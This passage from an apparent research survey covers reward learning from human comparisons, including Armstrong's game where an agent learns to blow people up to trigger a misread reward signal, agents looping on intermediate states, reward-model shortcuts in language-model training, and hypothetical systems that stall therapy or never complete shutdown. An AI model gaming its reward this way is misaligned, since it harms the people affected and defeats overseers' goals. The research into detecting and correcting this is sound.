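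| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | True return with learned reward | True return with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

The held-out comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data, so a feature that correlated with good performance in one set also did so in the other. Held-out accuracy therefore could not show that the model relied on such a feature. Poor reinforcement learning cannot explain the failures either. In Reacher, the failing agent earned a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the control agent, so the failing agent had done well on the reward it was trained on.

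The agent had learned to fold its arm and spin. The true reward depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the effort used. The reward model's input also contained the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speed at which each joint turned, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. High speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training runs, so the model gave it a small positive weight. Such a weight matters little until an agent exploits it. With a weight of 0.05, a difference of 2 in speed changes the reward by 0.1, but an agent that spins at a speed of 100 gains 5 in reward at every step.

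Performance in Reacher improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors that the researchers removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the model misused a relevant measurement. The true reward in Feeding depends on the distance between the spoon and the person's mouth. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, and the model learned to reward movement in that direction. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Direction had merely accompanied the valued feature, distance, although both come from the same numbers.

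More data had mixed effects. As the number of comparisons in Reacher rose from 780 to 52,326, accuracy on held-out pairs increased from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, the same increase in data raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3%. The problem largely disappeared in HalfCheetah, a running task. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs, so the model had little to learn. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly rated the control agent above the agent trained on comparisons.

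Itch Scratching was at the other extreme. Contact counts as scratching only if the tool has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The model received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but failed to combine them, even with more data, larger networks and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

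Leaving out a valued feature also shifts weight to the features that accompany it. When the Feeding model could not observe the food, it gave weight to a joint angle and to parts of the arm's movement, neither of which mattered. The robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. With a model that could observe everything relevant, the success rate in this experiment was 97%, so comparisons can be enough to teach the task in some set-ups. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without observing the food.

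Noisy labels made the problem worse. When a simulated rater chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons, the agent's performance collapsed even though accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. In the experiments with noise, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

The usual remedy, collecting comparisons during training, did not solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten runs from the current agent, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and retrained the reward model and the agent. The agent still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and different schedules might do better. They also tried penalising the agent for leaving the range of the training data, but the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too.

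### A game in which the score bar stands in for a rescue

Stuart Armstrong built a small video game called Humans that shows how such an error unfolds and how it might be corrected. People fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player scores a point for each one who leaves on the right. Obstacles block the way, and anyone delayed too long dies.

The player has two commands. Pressing "d" makes the rightmost person drill through the obstacle in front of them. Pressing "e" makes that person explode, which removes two blocks on either side but kills them and anyone nearby. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue. After an explosion, a large yellow frowny face covers the bar to remind a human player that the explosion was a mistake. The best strategy is to drill whenever someone reaches an obstacle, and pressing "d" constantly works almost as well.

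A person provides training data by playing several levels well and labelling each rescue as a reward. A neural network learns to recognise rescues from the ten frames before and the ten frames after each one. It was almost perfectly accurate on held-out recordings.

When a rescue happens, a small figure walks off the edge of the screen and the bar gets longer. Armstrong applied the causal test by editing frames so that only one of these happened. The network seldom responded to a rescue if the bar stayed still, but often responded to a growing bar without a rescue. It had mostly learned to detect the bar, which was the simpler pattern.

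This made no difference while the two changes always happened together. But the frowny face, a warning meant for human players, puts a large patch of yellow over the bar, and the network responded to it more strongly than to a real rescue. An agent trained on this reward learned to press "e" repeatedly, blowing up everyone on the screen, and the face became its main source of reward. When Armstrong retrained the network, its response to the explosion itself varied, but it always responded to the face.

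### Detecting the error and relearning the reward

The agent in this experiment then corrects itself without further help from a person. The procedure has four steps:

1. It collects the events that its reward model scores highly in its own play, along with the rewarded events from the training data. It divides each group by game level, into levels 0–9 and 10–19, which gives four sets of about 400 images.
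2. It trains a classifier to tell the four sets apart. The classifier separated the agent's events from the training events in its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the two groups of levels. The agent's high-scoring events therefore differ from the person's by more than one group of levels differs from the other.
3. It trains a second reward model on the original data, with its own high-scoring events added as examples of low reward. This estimates what the reward would be if the first model were wrong.
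4. It trains a new policy on the second reward and repeats the comparison. The new policy presses "d" all the time, and the classifier could not easily distinguish its high-scoring events from those in the training data.

A difference between the agent's events and the person's is only a reason for suspicion. An agent that finds a better strategy than its demonstrator will also reach unfamiliar states, as T-REX did in Atari games when it outscored its best demonstration. If the unfamiliar events were real successes, the third step would teach the agent to avoid them. The agent could instead show a person both sets of events and ask whether both deserve a high reward. Armstrong left this question out to see how far the agent could get alone.

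The agent now has two candidate rewards, either of which could be right. Armstrong tested several ways of combining them. Two of these maximise the lower of the two rewards, one state by state and the other over the whole episode. The others put the rewards on a common scale, using the best return an agent can achieve under each, and then take a weighted average.

Both worst-case rules saved almost everyone. Averaging the two rewards worked almost as well when the original, faulty reward had half the weight of the corrected one, but was disastrous when the faulty reward had twice the weight. Equal weights gave intermediate results that varied widely between runs.

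Suppose, for example, that exploding everyone earns 1 under the faulty reward and 0 under the corrected one. Saving everyone earns 0.3 under the faulty reward, because each rescue makes the bar grow, and 1 under the corrected one.

| Rule | Explode everyone | Save everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Worse of the two rewards | 0 | 0.3 |
| Faulty reward has half the weight | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.65 |
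| Faulty reward has twice the weight | 0.67 | 0.53 |

With these numbers, the agent switches from saving people to exploding them once the faulty reward has more than about 59% of the total weight. Equal weights are fairly close to that point, which fits the unstable results. The worst-case rules need no weights, but they protect people only if at least one candidate penalises the harmful behaviour.

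### Removing an exploit without teaching the concept

The corrected agent saved people, but it may not have learned what a rescue is. A programmer who reran Armstrong's code measured how the reward model responded to each feature alone. These results are unreviewed and concern a single small game.

Adding the agent's explosions as negative examples barely changed the response to a growing bar without a rescue, which went from 0.578 to 0.597. The response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near zero. This held for every number of negative examples up to 720, the number Armstrong had used. The new model had apparently learned to ignore the frowny face while still relying on the bar.

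The programmer suggests that this happened because the negative examples came from the agent's own play. The game always extends the bar when someone is saved, so no recording contains a rescue without the extension. Negative examples can show that a particular trick earns nothing, but not that a rescue counts on its own.

Counterfactual positive examples worked better. The programmer edited frames of rescues so that the bar stayed still, and labelled them as rewards. On levels that the model had not trained on, as few as 40 of these examples raised the response to a rescue with a frozen bar above zero and cut the response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191. The response to the bar fell even though no frame of the bar growing alone was labelled negative. This is probably because the rescue was now the only feature present in every positive example, so the bar was less useful for predicting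 the label.

The small increase after the negative examples is probably noise, because it is smaller than the difference between the starting values of 0.578 and 0.516. The fall to 0.191 is much larger, although the model still responded somewhat to the bar.

### What carries over to rankings

The learner in this game trained on labelled reward events, so it already knew when the reward had increased. A learner that sees only rankings must also solve the credit assignment problem. If each rescue is worth h and each growth of the bar is worth b, a person who always prefers the run with more rescues reveals only that h + b is positive, and the bar could account for the whole sum. Similarly, the comparison during the fire could not separate the unharmed person from the broken door.

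The standard training method then gives more weight to whichever feature produces the larger signal. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum, starts with weights of zero, and receives a signal of 1 for a rescue and 3 for the growth of the bar. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3. Multiplying each weight by its signal gives contributions in the ratio 1 to 9, so the bar accounts for 90% of the reward for a rescue. If an explosion then puts five times as much yellow on the screen as a rescue, it earns 45 on a scale where a real rescue earns 10. A deep network doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the example shows how a model can fit every ranking and still give the explosion a higher reward.

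Brown and colleagues avoided this problem in their Atari experiments by masking the score and the number of lives. That works if the designer knows in advance which features to hide. A person could also rank edited runs. If they are indifferent between a rescue in which the bar grows and one in which the bar is frozen, then h + b = h, so b is zero. Rankings of unedited runs could not establish this.

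### Extending a concept when its features come apart

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering, which he defines as the features a goal was built on no longer working as they did before. He calls the attempt to extend the goal to the new situation concept extrapolation.

One of Armstrong's examples is a set of pictures in which smiling people appear with the word "happy" and other people with the word "sad". A system learns its reward from these pictures and later gains the ability to change the text, so it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong proposes that the system should notice that expression and text no longer go together and generate several candidate rewards, such as one based on the face and one based on the word. The Humans agent did something similar when it trained its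 second reward model.

There can be very many candidate features. Armstrong describes images that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two ways to classify them, by the top digit or by the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that classifies them correctly. Unlabelled images can narrow the choice. If the system later sees many images of a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, other distinctions become useful.

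In the Humans game, the unlabelled images came from the agent's own play. Yellow patches and rescues sometimes appeared separately in these images, but every rescue came with a growing bar, so the images could not lead to a candidate reward based on the rescue alone.

Generating candidates also doesn't show which one people would want. Armstrong points out that some concepts have more than one reasonable successor. The everyday idea of temperature, for instance, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat and cold. He told AXRP that no theory shows concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and that he considers its difficulty mainly an experimental question.

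### Accompanying features in language-model training

Language model developers train reward models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Length, formatting and tone often correlate with an answer's quality, so a reward model can learn to reward them instead of quality.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that predict choices in seven datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the difference between two answers with a few active features, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. On average, about four active features per pair achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

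In one dataset, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Yet 75% of the people who rated these answers described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject, even for prompts where it is relevant. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices and may not cause them. One could test for causation by adding a point about sustainability to an otherwise identical answer and asking people to rank the two versions, using some prompts where the subject is relevant and some where it isn't.

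Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built a method called Crome that trains reward models on altered answers. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the improved version counts as preferred. Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to it, so the pair counts as a tie, whatever the difference in style. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

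loss = − ½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training on ties therefore discourages the model from scoring answers by features that remain when relevance is gone.

On the RewardBench test set, Bradley-Terry reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 9B language model were 79.1% accurate with standard training and 85.5% accurate with Crome. On safety questions, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. RRM, an earlier method, scored 83.5% overall and did better than Crome on difficult chat questions (69.2% versus 65.8%).

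The researchers also tested reward models that read both answers together. They changed the test in ways that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than RRM under 21 of 23 types of change, but its average accuracy was still about 20% lower than on the original test, only slightly less than RRM's drop of about 22%.

Crome approximates the causal test, but people do not label the rewritten pairs. The labels follow from the instructions to the language model, so they reflect what people value only if the model's list of attributes is right. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that rewriting an answer to improve one attribute can change others, such as when a clearer answer is also longer. They use the tied pairs partly to correct for this, and versions trained without any ties were less robust.

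They also assume that the link between valued attributes and reward stays the same across raters, while accidental correlations may change. A link that changes between raters is therefore a useful clue that a feature merely accompanies what they value, but it is not a reliable test. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Humour may merely accompany valued features in both, but it is also possible that people on Reddit enjoy jokes and people who consult an assistant do not.

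Other methods constrain the reward model directly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors in an answer that should affect the reward from those that should not, and aims for a reward that stays the same when only the latter change. Because true counterfactuals, such as the same answer at half the length, are hard to write, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead requires the reward to be statistically independent of features such as length. Under the paper's causal assumptions, this independence is necessary but does not guarantee that the model has learned the right reward. The assumptions matter because a correct reward will also correlate with length if longer answers in the data are better because they are more complete. Removing the correlation would then penalise complete answers.

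## Ends, means and the rater's beliefs

A learner can also reward the wrong feature when that feature does help bring about what the person wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

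Reinforcement learning distinguishes the reward of a state, r(s), from its value, V(s), which also includes what the state leads to:

V(s) = r(s) + expected sum of later rewards

Value therefore depends on the reward, how the environment works and how the agent will behave. The optimal value, V\*, assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. In the fire example, suppose the robot has just broken the door and stands in the open doorway. The doorway has a reward of 0 but a value of 10, because the person can now leave unharmed.

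### Three models of how a rater judges a clip

The standard method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards earned in it, but they may also consider where the behaviour seems to be heading. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people judge it by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards earned in the clip plus those the rater expects to follow.

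Write s₀ for the first state of a clip, s_T for the last, and Σr for the sum of the rewards before the last state. If chance plays no part, the three scores are:

| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σr |
| Regret (lower is better) | V\*(s₀) − (Σr + V\*(s_T)) |
| Bootstrapped return | Σr + V(s_T) |

Each model applies the logistic function to the difference between two clips' scores to get the probability that the rater prefers one to the other. In the regret formula, V\*(s₀) is the best return available at the start, and the bracketed term is the best return still possible given what the clip shows. The V in the bootstrapped return is the return the rater expects, and that expectation may be wrong.

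When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues calculate regret by comparing the expected return of each action with that of the best action. Regret then measures the quality of decisions, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Marklund and Van Roy call the negative of regret the cumulative advantage.

Suppose two raters compare two clips from the fire example. In one, the robot breaks the door and the clip ends in the open doorway. In the other, the robot waits until a rescue is no longer possible. Both raters value the person being unharmed at +10 and a broken door at −2. One understands the situation, and the other wrongly believes that sprinklers will put out the fire in time.

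| | Informed rater | Rater who expects sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return: break, wait | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Regret: break, wait | 0, 8 | 2, 0 |
| Bootstrapped return: break, wait | 8, 0 | 8, 10 |
| Probability of preferring "break" under partial return | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability of preferring "break" under regret or bootstrapped return | 0.9997 | 0.12 |

Now suppose that the raters do take the future into account, and the learner infers the reward from their choices. The informed rater's choices imply a difference of 8 in favour of breaking the door. A learner that assumes partial return infers that a broken door is worth +8, mistaking a means for an end. A learner that assumes regret, and has the information that the building has no sprinklers, correctly infers that the rescue and the broken door are together worth 8.

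The other rater's choices imply a difference of −2. The learner that assumes regret now infers that saving the person is not worth a broken door. The learner that assumes partial return correctly assigns the broken door a value of −2, but only because this rater expects the same future after both clips, so that expectation cancels out of the comparison.

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return cannot separate the reward from the raters' expectations about the future using this comparison alone. It also needs other comparisons, such as between complete runs, which leave no future to predict. From these it could learn that a broken door is worth −2 to both raters, and then attribute the rest of their choices to their expectations.

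Comparing complete runs avoids the problem for the other learners too. Knox and colleagues note that regret and partial return predict the same choices when the task is deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. However, complete runs make credit assignment harder.

### What each model allows a learner to identify

If people judge by partial return, rankings have the limits described earlier. Knox and colleagues add that single-step clips do not reveal how much the person discounts later rewards, and that the best-known use of the method, training language models, relies on such clips.

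If people judge by regret, Knox and colleagues prove that even error-free rankings identify the set of optimal policies. The argument has four steps:

1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
2. The clips that the person ranks highest are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. These clips contain every optimal action in every state, and so determine the optimal policies.
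4. Any reward function that reproduces the whole ranking must put the same clips at the top, so it has the same optimal policies.

For example, suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win some prize. A person who ranks outcomes puts winning above earning 0 and earning 0 above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A person who ranks by regret prefers the risky action if the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action if the prize is 9.

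The proof requires a ranking of every possible clip and a rater who can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less able to make this distinction where they lack expertise. The result also covers only optimal policies in the environment where the rankings were made, so it does not show what the person values for its own sake.

For bootstrapped return, Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person's preferences between endless futures follow some reward function, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must also imagine every future with the same beliefs about how the world works and how the agent behaves, and the starting point must not affect the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V fits the rankings, and the r in any such pair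 orders endless futures as the person does, even if those beliefs are false.

This works because clips that end in the same state have the same expected future reward, so a comparison between them depends only on the rewards earned during the clips. The assumption that the rater's beliefs stay fixed is questionable, because people learn from what they watch. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to raters who revise their beliefs during a clip.

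A test of the method used two simulated raters on a grid of 25 squares. Both raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed that the robot could pass through an outer wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations varied more between states, and faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state.

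Marklund and Van Roy also analyze what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data ends up with a reward that ranks policies the way the person does.

| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs about the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
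| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, partly because the model is flexible enough to include partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. That flexibility is also a reason to expect it to need more data. The assumption does not protect against a rater who judges by regret and has false beliefs, so it matters how people actually judge.

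### How people ranked clips of a delivery van

Knox and colleagues studied this with online workers who ranked clips of a van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface, and some squares held a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. The workers first learned these rules, with points presented as dollars, and practised driving the van. The researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

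They then measured how well each model predicted preferences that it had not been fitted to:

| Model | Average cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing at 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.62 means that the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of 54%, and a loss of 0.57 means 57%. Some of the remaining error may come from pairs that people judged equal, for which no model of this kind can achieve a loss below 0.69.

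The researchers also grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return. In the two groups with enough data to test, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (a correlation of at least 0.3 in each group). This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards earned in the clip. But the test combined the values of the first and last states, so it does not show whether people judge by regret, which uses both, or by bootstrapped return, which uses only the last.

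Both models led to near-optimal driving when the learner had at least about 180 preferences. With roughly 18 to 90, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. The data included a second batch of clips that the researchers collected specifically to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

The researchers taught the workers the reward function, so the study measured how people turn known rewards into rankings. People who rank behaviour by their own values may be less sure what they value and what an action will lead to. The van's moves also involved no chance, so the study did not test whether people prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome.

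### Learning the advantage and mistaking it for reward

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, it learns the optimal advantage of each action instead of its reward. The advantage is the expected return of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, minus the expected return of behaving optimally from the start. When chance plays no part, the advantage of an action a that leads from s to s′ is

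A\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This is potential shaping with V\* as the potential, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in an undiscounted task. In the fire example, the value is 8 before the door is broken and 10 afterwards. Breaking the door has an advantage of −2 + 10 − 8 = 0, and waiting until it is too late has an advantage of 0 + 0 − 8 = −8. A robot that maximises the advantage therefore still breaks the door.

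Knox and others examined this mistake in a 2024 paper, *Learning optimal advantage from preferences and mistaking it for reward*. As Marklund and colleagues summarise it, Knox and others note that an exact optimal advantage function preserves the optimal policies. But in a set of tasks that end, agents did poorly when they maximised a learned approximation of that function. One possible reason is that every optimal action has an advantage of exactly zero. If there is no penalty for delay and a small error gives +0.01 to each step of a harmless loop, an agent scores more by repeating the loop forever than by finishing the task.

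Even an exact advantage function depends on the rater's beliefs and the training environment. During the fire, the learned reward for breaking the door is 0, which hides the penalty of 2. A robot that later receives a key would have no record that an undamaged door is better. If a rater thinks that the robot can pass through a wall, the learned reward will favour driving into the wall. Marklund and Van Roy use this case to show that advantages learned from a mistaken rater can produce bad behaviour in the real environment.

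### How a small reward for a means can ruin a policy

A learner can also mistake value for reward. This is worse than mistaking advantage for reward, because an agent rewarded by advantage gains only once from an improvement in its prospects, while one rewarded by value gains at every step it spends in a promising state.

Marklund and colleagues demonstrate the danger in a three-state environment. Their paper later appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026.

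- A waiting state, with reward 0. If the agent chooses "move", it has a small probability ε of reaching the means on each step and otherwise remains where it is.
- A means, with reward −1. Choosing "move" takes the agent to the goal, and choosing "stay" keeps it at the means.
- A goal, with a large reward M. The agent then returns to the waiting state.

The aim is to maximise the average reward per step over unlimited time. The best policy always moves, and its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy moves to the means and stays there forever, so its average reward is −1.

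The learned reward r̂ mixes the true reward with the optimal value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Here β is the degree of confusion. It ranges from just above 0 to 1, where the learner treats value as the whole reward. The definition also allows rescaling r̂ or shifting it by a constant, neither of which affects the best policy here. V\* now measures future rewards relative to the long-run average, because their plain sum would be infinite.

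Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If we set the value of the waiting state to zero, the means has a value of 97 and the goal has a value of 99. With β = 0.05, the learned reward is 0 in the waiting state, 3.9 at the means and just under 100 at the goal. Always moving then earns about 1.02 of learned reward per step, while staying at the means earns 3.9 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means, and its true average reward is −1.

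The goal still has by far the highest learned reward, and the ranking of all three states is plausible. But the agent can collect the reward at the goal only once every 102 steps, and the smaller reward at the means on every step.

The theorem says that for any minimum degree of confusion, however small, the agent will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof shows that M > 9/β² and ε < β/3 are sufficient. For β = 0.05, that requires M to be above 3,600, but as the example shows, the failure can begin at much lower values. With M = 100, the formulas give the following thresholds:

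| Chance per step of leaving the waiting state (ε) | Average steps per round trip | Degree of confusion above which the agent stays at the means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,002 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 102 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | Never |

A second theorem shows how ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion. Suppose a rater judges by bootstrapped return and compares single steps from the same state. The reward of the shared first state cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states that follow. A learner that assumes partial return attributes the whole difference to reward. If the comparisons connect all the states, with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state environment, a learner that makes this mistake chooses the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about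 1.01 for ε = 0.01.

### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that together make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and it can reach the goal only once because completing the level ends the game. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues attribute both failures to rewards for promising states. They add that the Private Eye agent sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests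 that the learned reward also counted near misses as successes.

Programmers have made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand. In a boat-racing game, an agent that received points for hitting targets along the course circled through the same targets without finishing the race. An agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle closer to its destination circled the destination without arriving.

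Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn a reward for a patient's short periods of resisting a compulsion, which are an early step in treatment. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist could get more reward by repeating the early step forever. In the second, a person wants a system to shut down, but a learned reward for steps towards shutdown could give the system a reason to keep taking those steps and never finish.

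These cases make the mechanism plausible, but the theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect longer clips to produce some blend of the two and still cause severe failures, but they prove the result only for single steps.

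The result also depends on the agent being patient. In the example with β = 0.05, if the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, staying at the means is worth 39 in learned reward and moving on is worth more than 90, so the agent goes to the goal. With a factor of 0.99, staying is worth 390 and moving on about 201, so it stays. A fixed time limit can also help, because near the end the agent earns more by going to the goal than by waiting.

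### When the rater is wrong about what happened

The rater who expected sprinklers was wrong about the future, but raters can also misunderstand what a clip shows. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and rewarded the behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner should treat such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the rater believed they saw.

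The learner needs a human belief model, which represents each trajectory as two lists of feature strengths, one for what happened and one for what the rater believes happened after watching it. The true return is the sum of the actual feature strengths, each multiplied by its weight in the person's values. The rating uses the same weights with the believed strengths instead.

Suppose the two possible features are the hand grasping the ball, with weight g, and the hand stopping in front of the ball, with weight h. The person's true weights are g = 10 and h = 0. The raters see only the view from the front.

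| Behaviour | What happened (grasp, stop in front) | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| The hand stops in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| The hand stays still | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

A learner that applies each rating to what the robot actually did assigns a value of 10 to stopping in front of the ball. The robot might then learn to stop there instead of grasping the ball, since stopping is easier. If the learner is given the rater's beliefs, it treats both ratings of 10 as evidence that g = 10. But it learns nothing about h, because the rater never believes that the hand has stopped in front of the ball.

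Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as all the differences in return that the ratings cannot rule out. This ambiguity disappears if every change to the weights that preserves all the ratings also preserves all the true returns. They call a belief model with this property complete. A belief model is complete if each list of actual feature strengths can be written as a weighted sum of the lists that raters believe. If nothing is known about the weights in advance, this condition is also necessary.

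In the example, a side camera would help even if it left the rater unsure. Suppose the rater watches from the side as the hand stops in front of the ball, thinks there is a 50% chance that it grasped the ball, and gives a rating of 5. The learner knows that g = 10, so it can solve 0.5g + 0.5h = 5 to get h = 0. The rater still has a partly false belief about every attempt that stops short. The ambiguity disappears because the learner knows those beliefs and they vary enough to separate the features. It would also disappear without the second camera if the designer already knew that stopping in front of the ball has no value in itself.

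The method's accuracy depends on how accurate the belief model is. If the designer wrongly assumes that the side view also convinces the rater that the hand grasped the ball, the rating of 5 contradicts the earlier ratings of 10, and the learner fits a compromise value of g that is too low. Like the assumptions about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, a belief model cannot be inferred from the ratings alone. The main theory also assumes that people can give each clip an exact score, although Lang and Forré cover comparisons in an appendix.

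Lang and Forré show that a belief model can be trivial, such as one with a single feature, "goodness", that has one number for how good each trajectory is and another for how good the rater believes it to be. Such a model fits any ratings, but a designer who could write it down would already know the person's values. The approach is therefore useful only if people's beliefs about a clip are easier to find out than their values.

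Because no one can list all the features a person uses, Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the belief model be exact. A substitute is good enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. It would need to contain the concepts people use and reflect what people believe when they watch a clip. They call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

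## What a justification is and what a cited feature can mean

A justification is the reason a person gives for an action or for preferring one trajectory to another. It can supply information that a ranking leaves out. For example, a rater who preferred the run in which the robot waited could explain that they expected sprinklers to put out the fire. But "reason" has several meanings, and a reason can favour an act without naming anything the person values.

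### Three things called a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason:

- A normative reason is a fact that favours an action.
- A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent took to favour the action and acted on.
- An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the agent acted.

In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. Othello's motivating reason is her infidelity. Because she is faithful, this is not a normative reason, even if infidelity could ever favour murder. His belief that she is unfaithful explains the killing.

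The rater who expected sprinklers made a similar mistake. Their motivating reason was that sprinklers would put out the fire, and the explanation for their rating was that they believed this. A learner that corrects for false beliefs, as Lang and Forré propose, needs information about the belief. The rater will probably talk about the sprinklers instead, because people deciding what to do usually think about the world rather than their own minds.

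The same fact can both favour an act and motivate it. A finance minister may introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for the tax. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and then cite child obesity in public. The reason she cites does favour the tax, but it did not motivate her.

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone runs into a burning house to save a trapped child, but only because they expect praise and a reward. If they say "there was a child inside", a learner could correctly conclude that the child's safety is worth protecting, but would be wrong to conclude that the rescuer cares about the child for the child's own sake.

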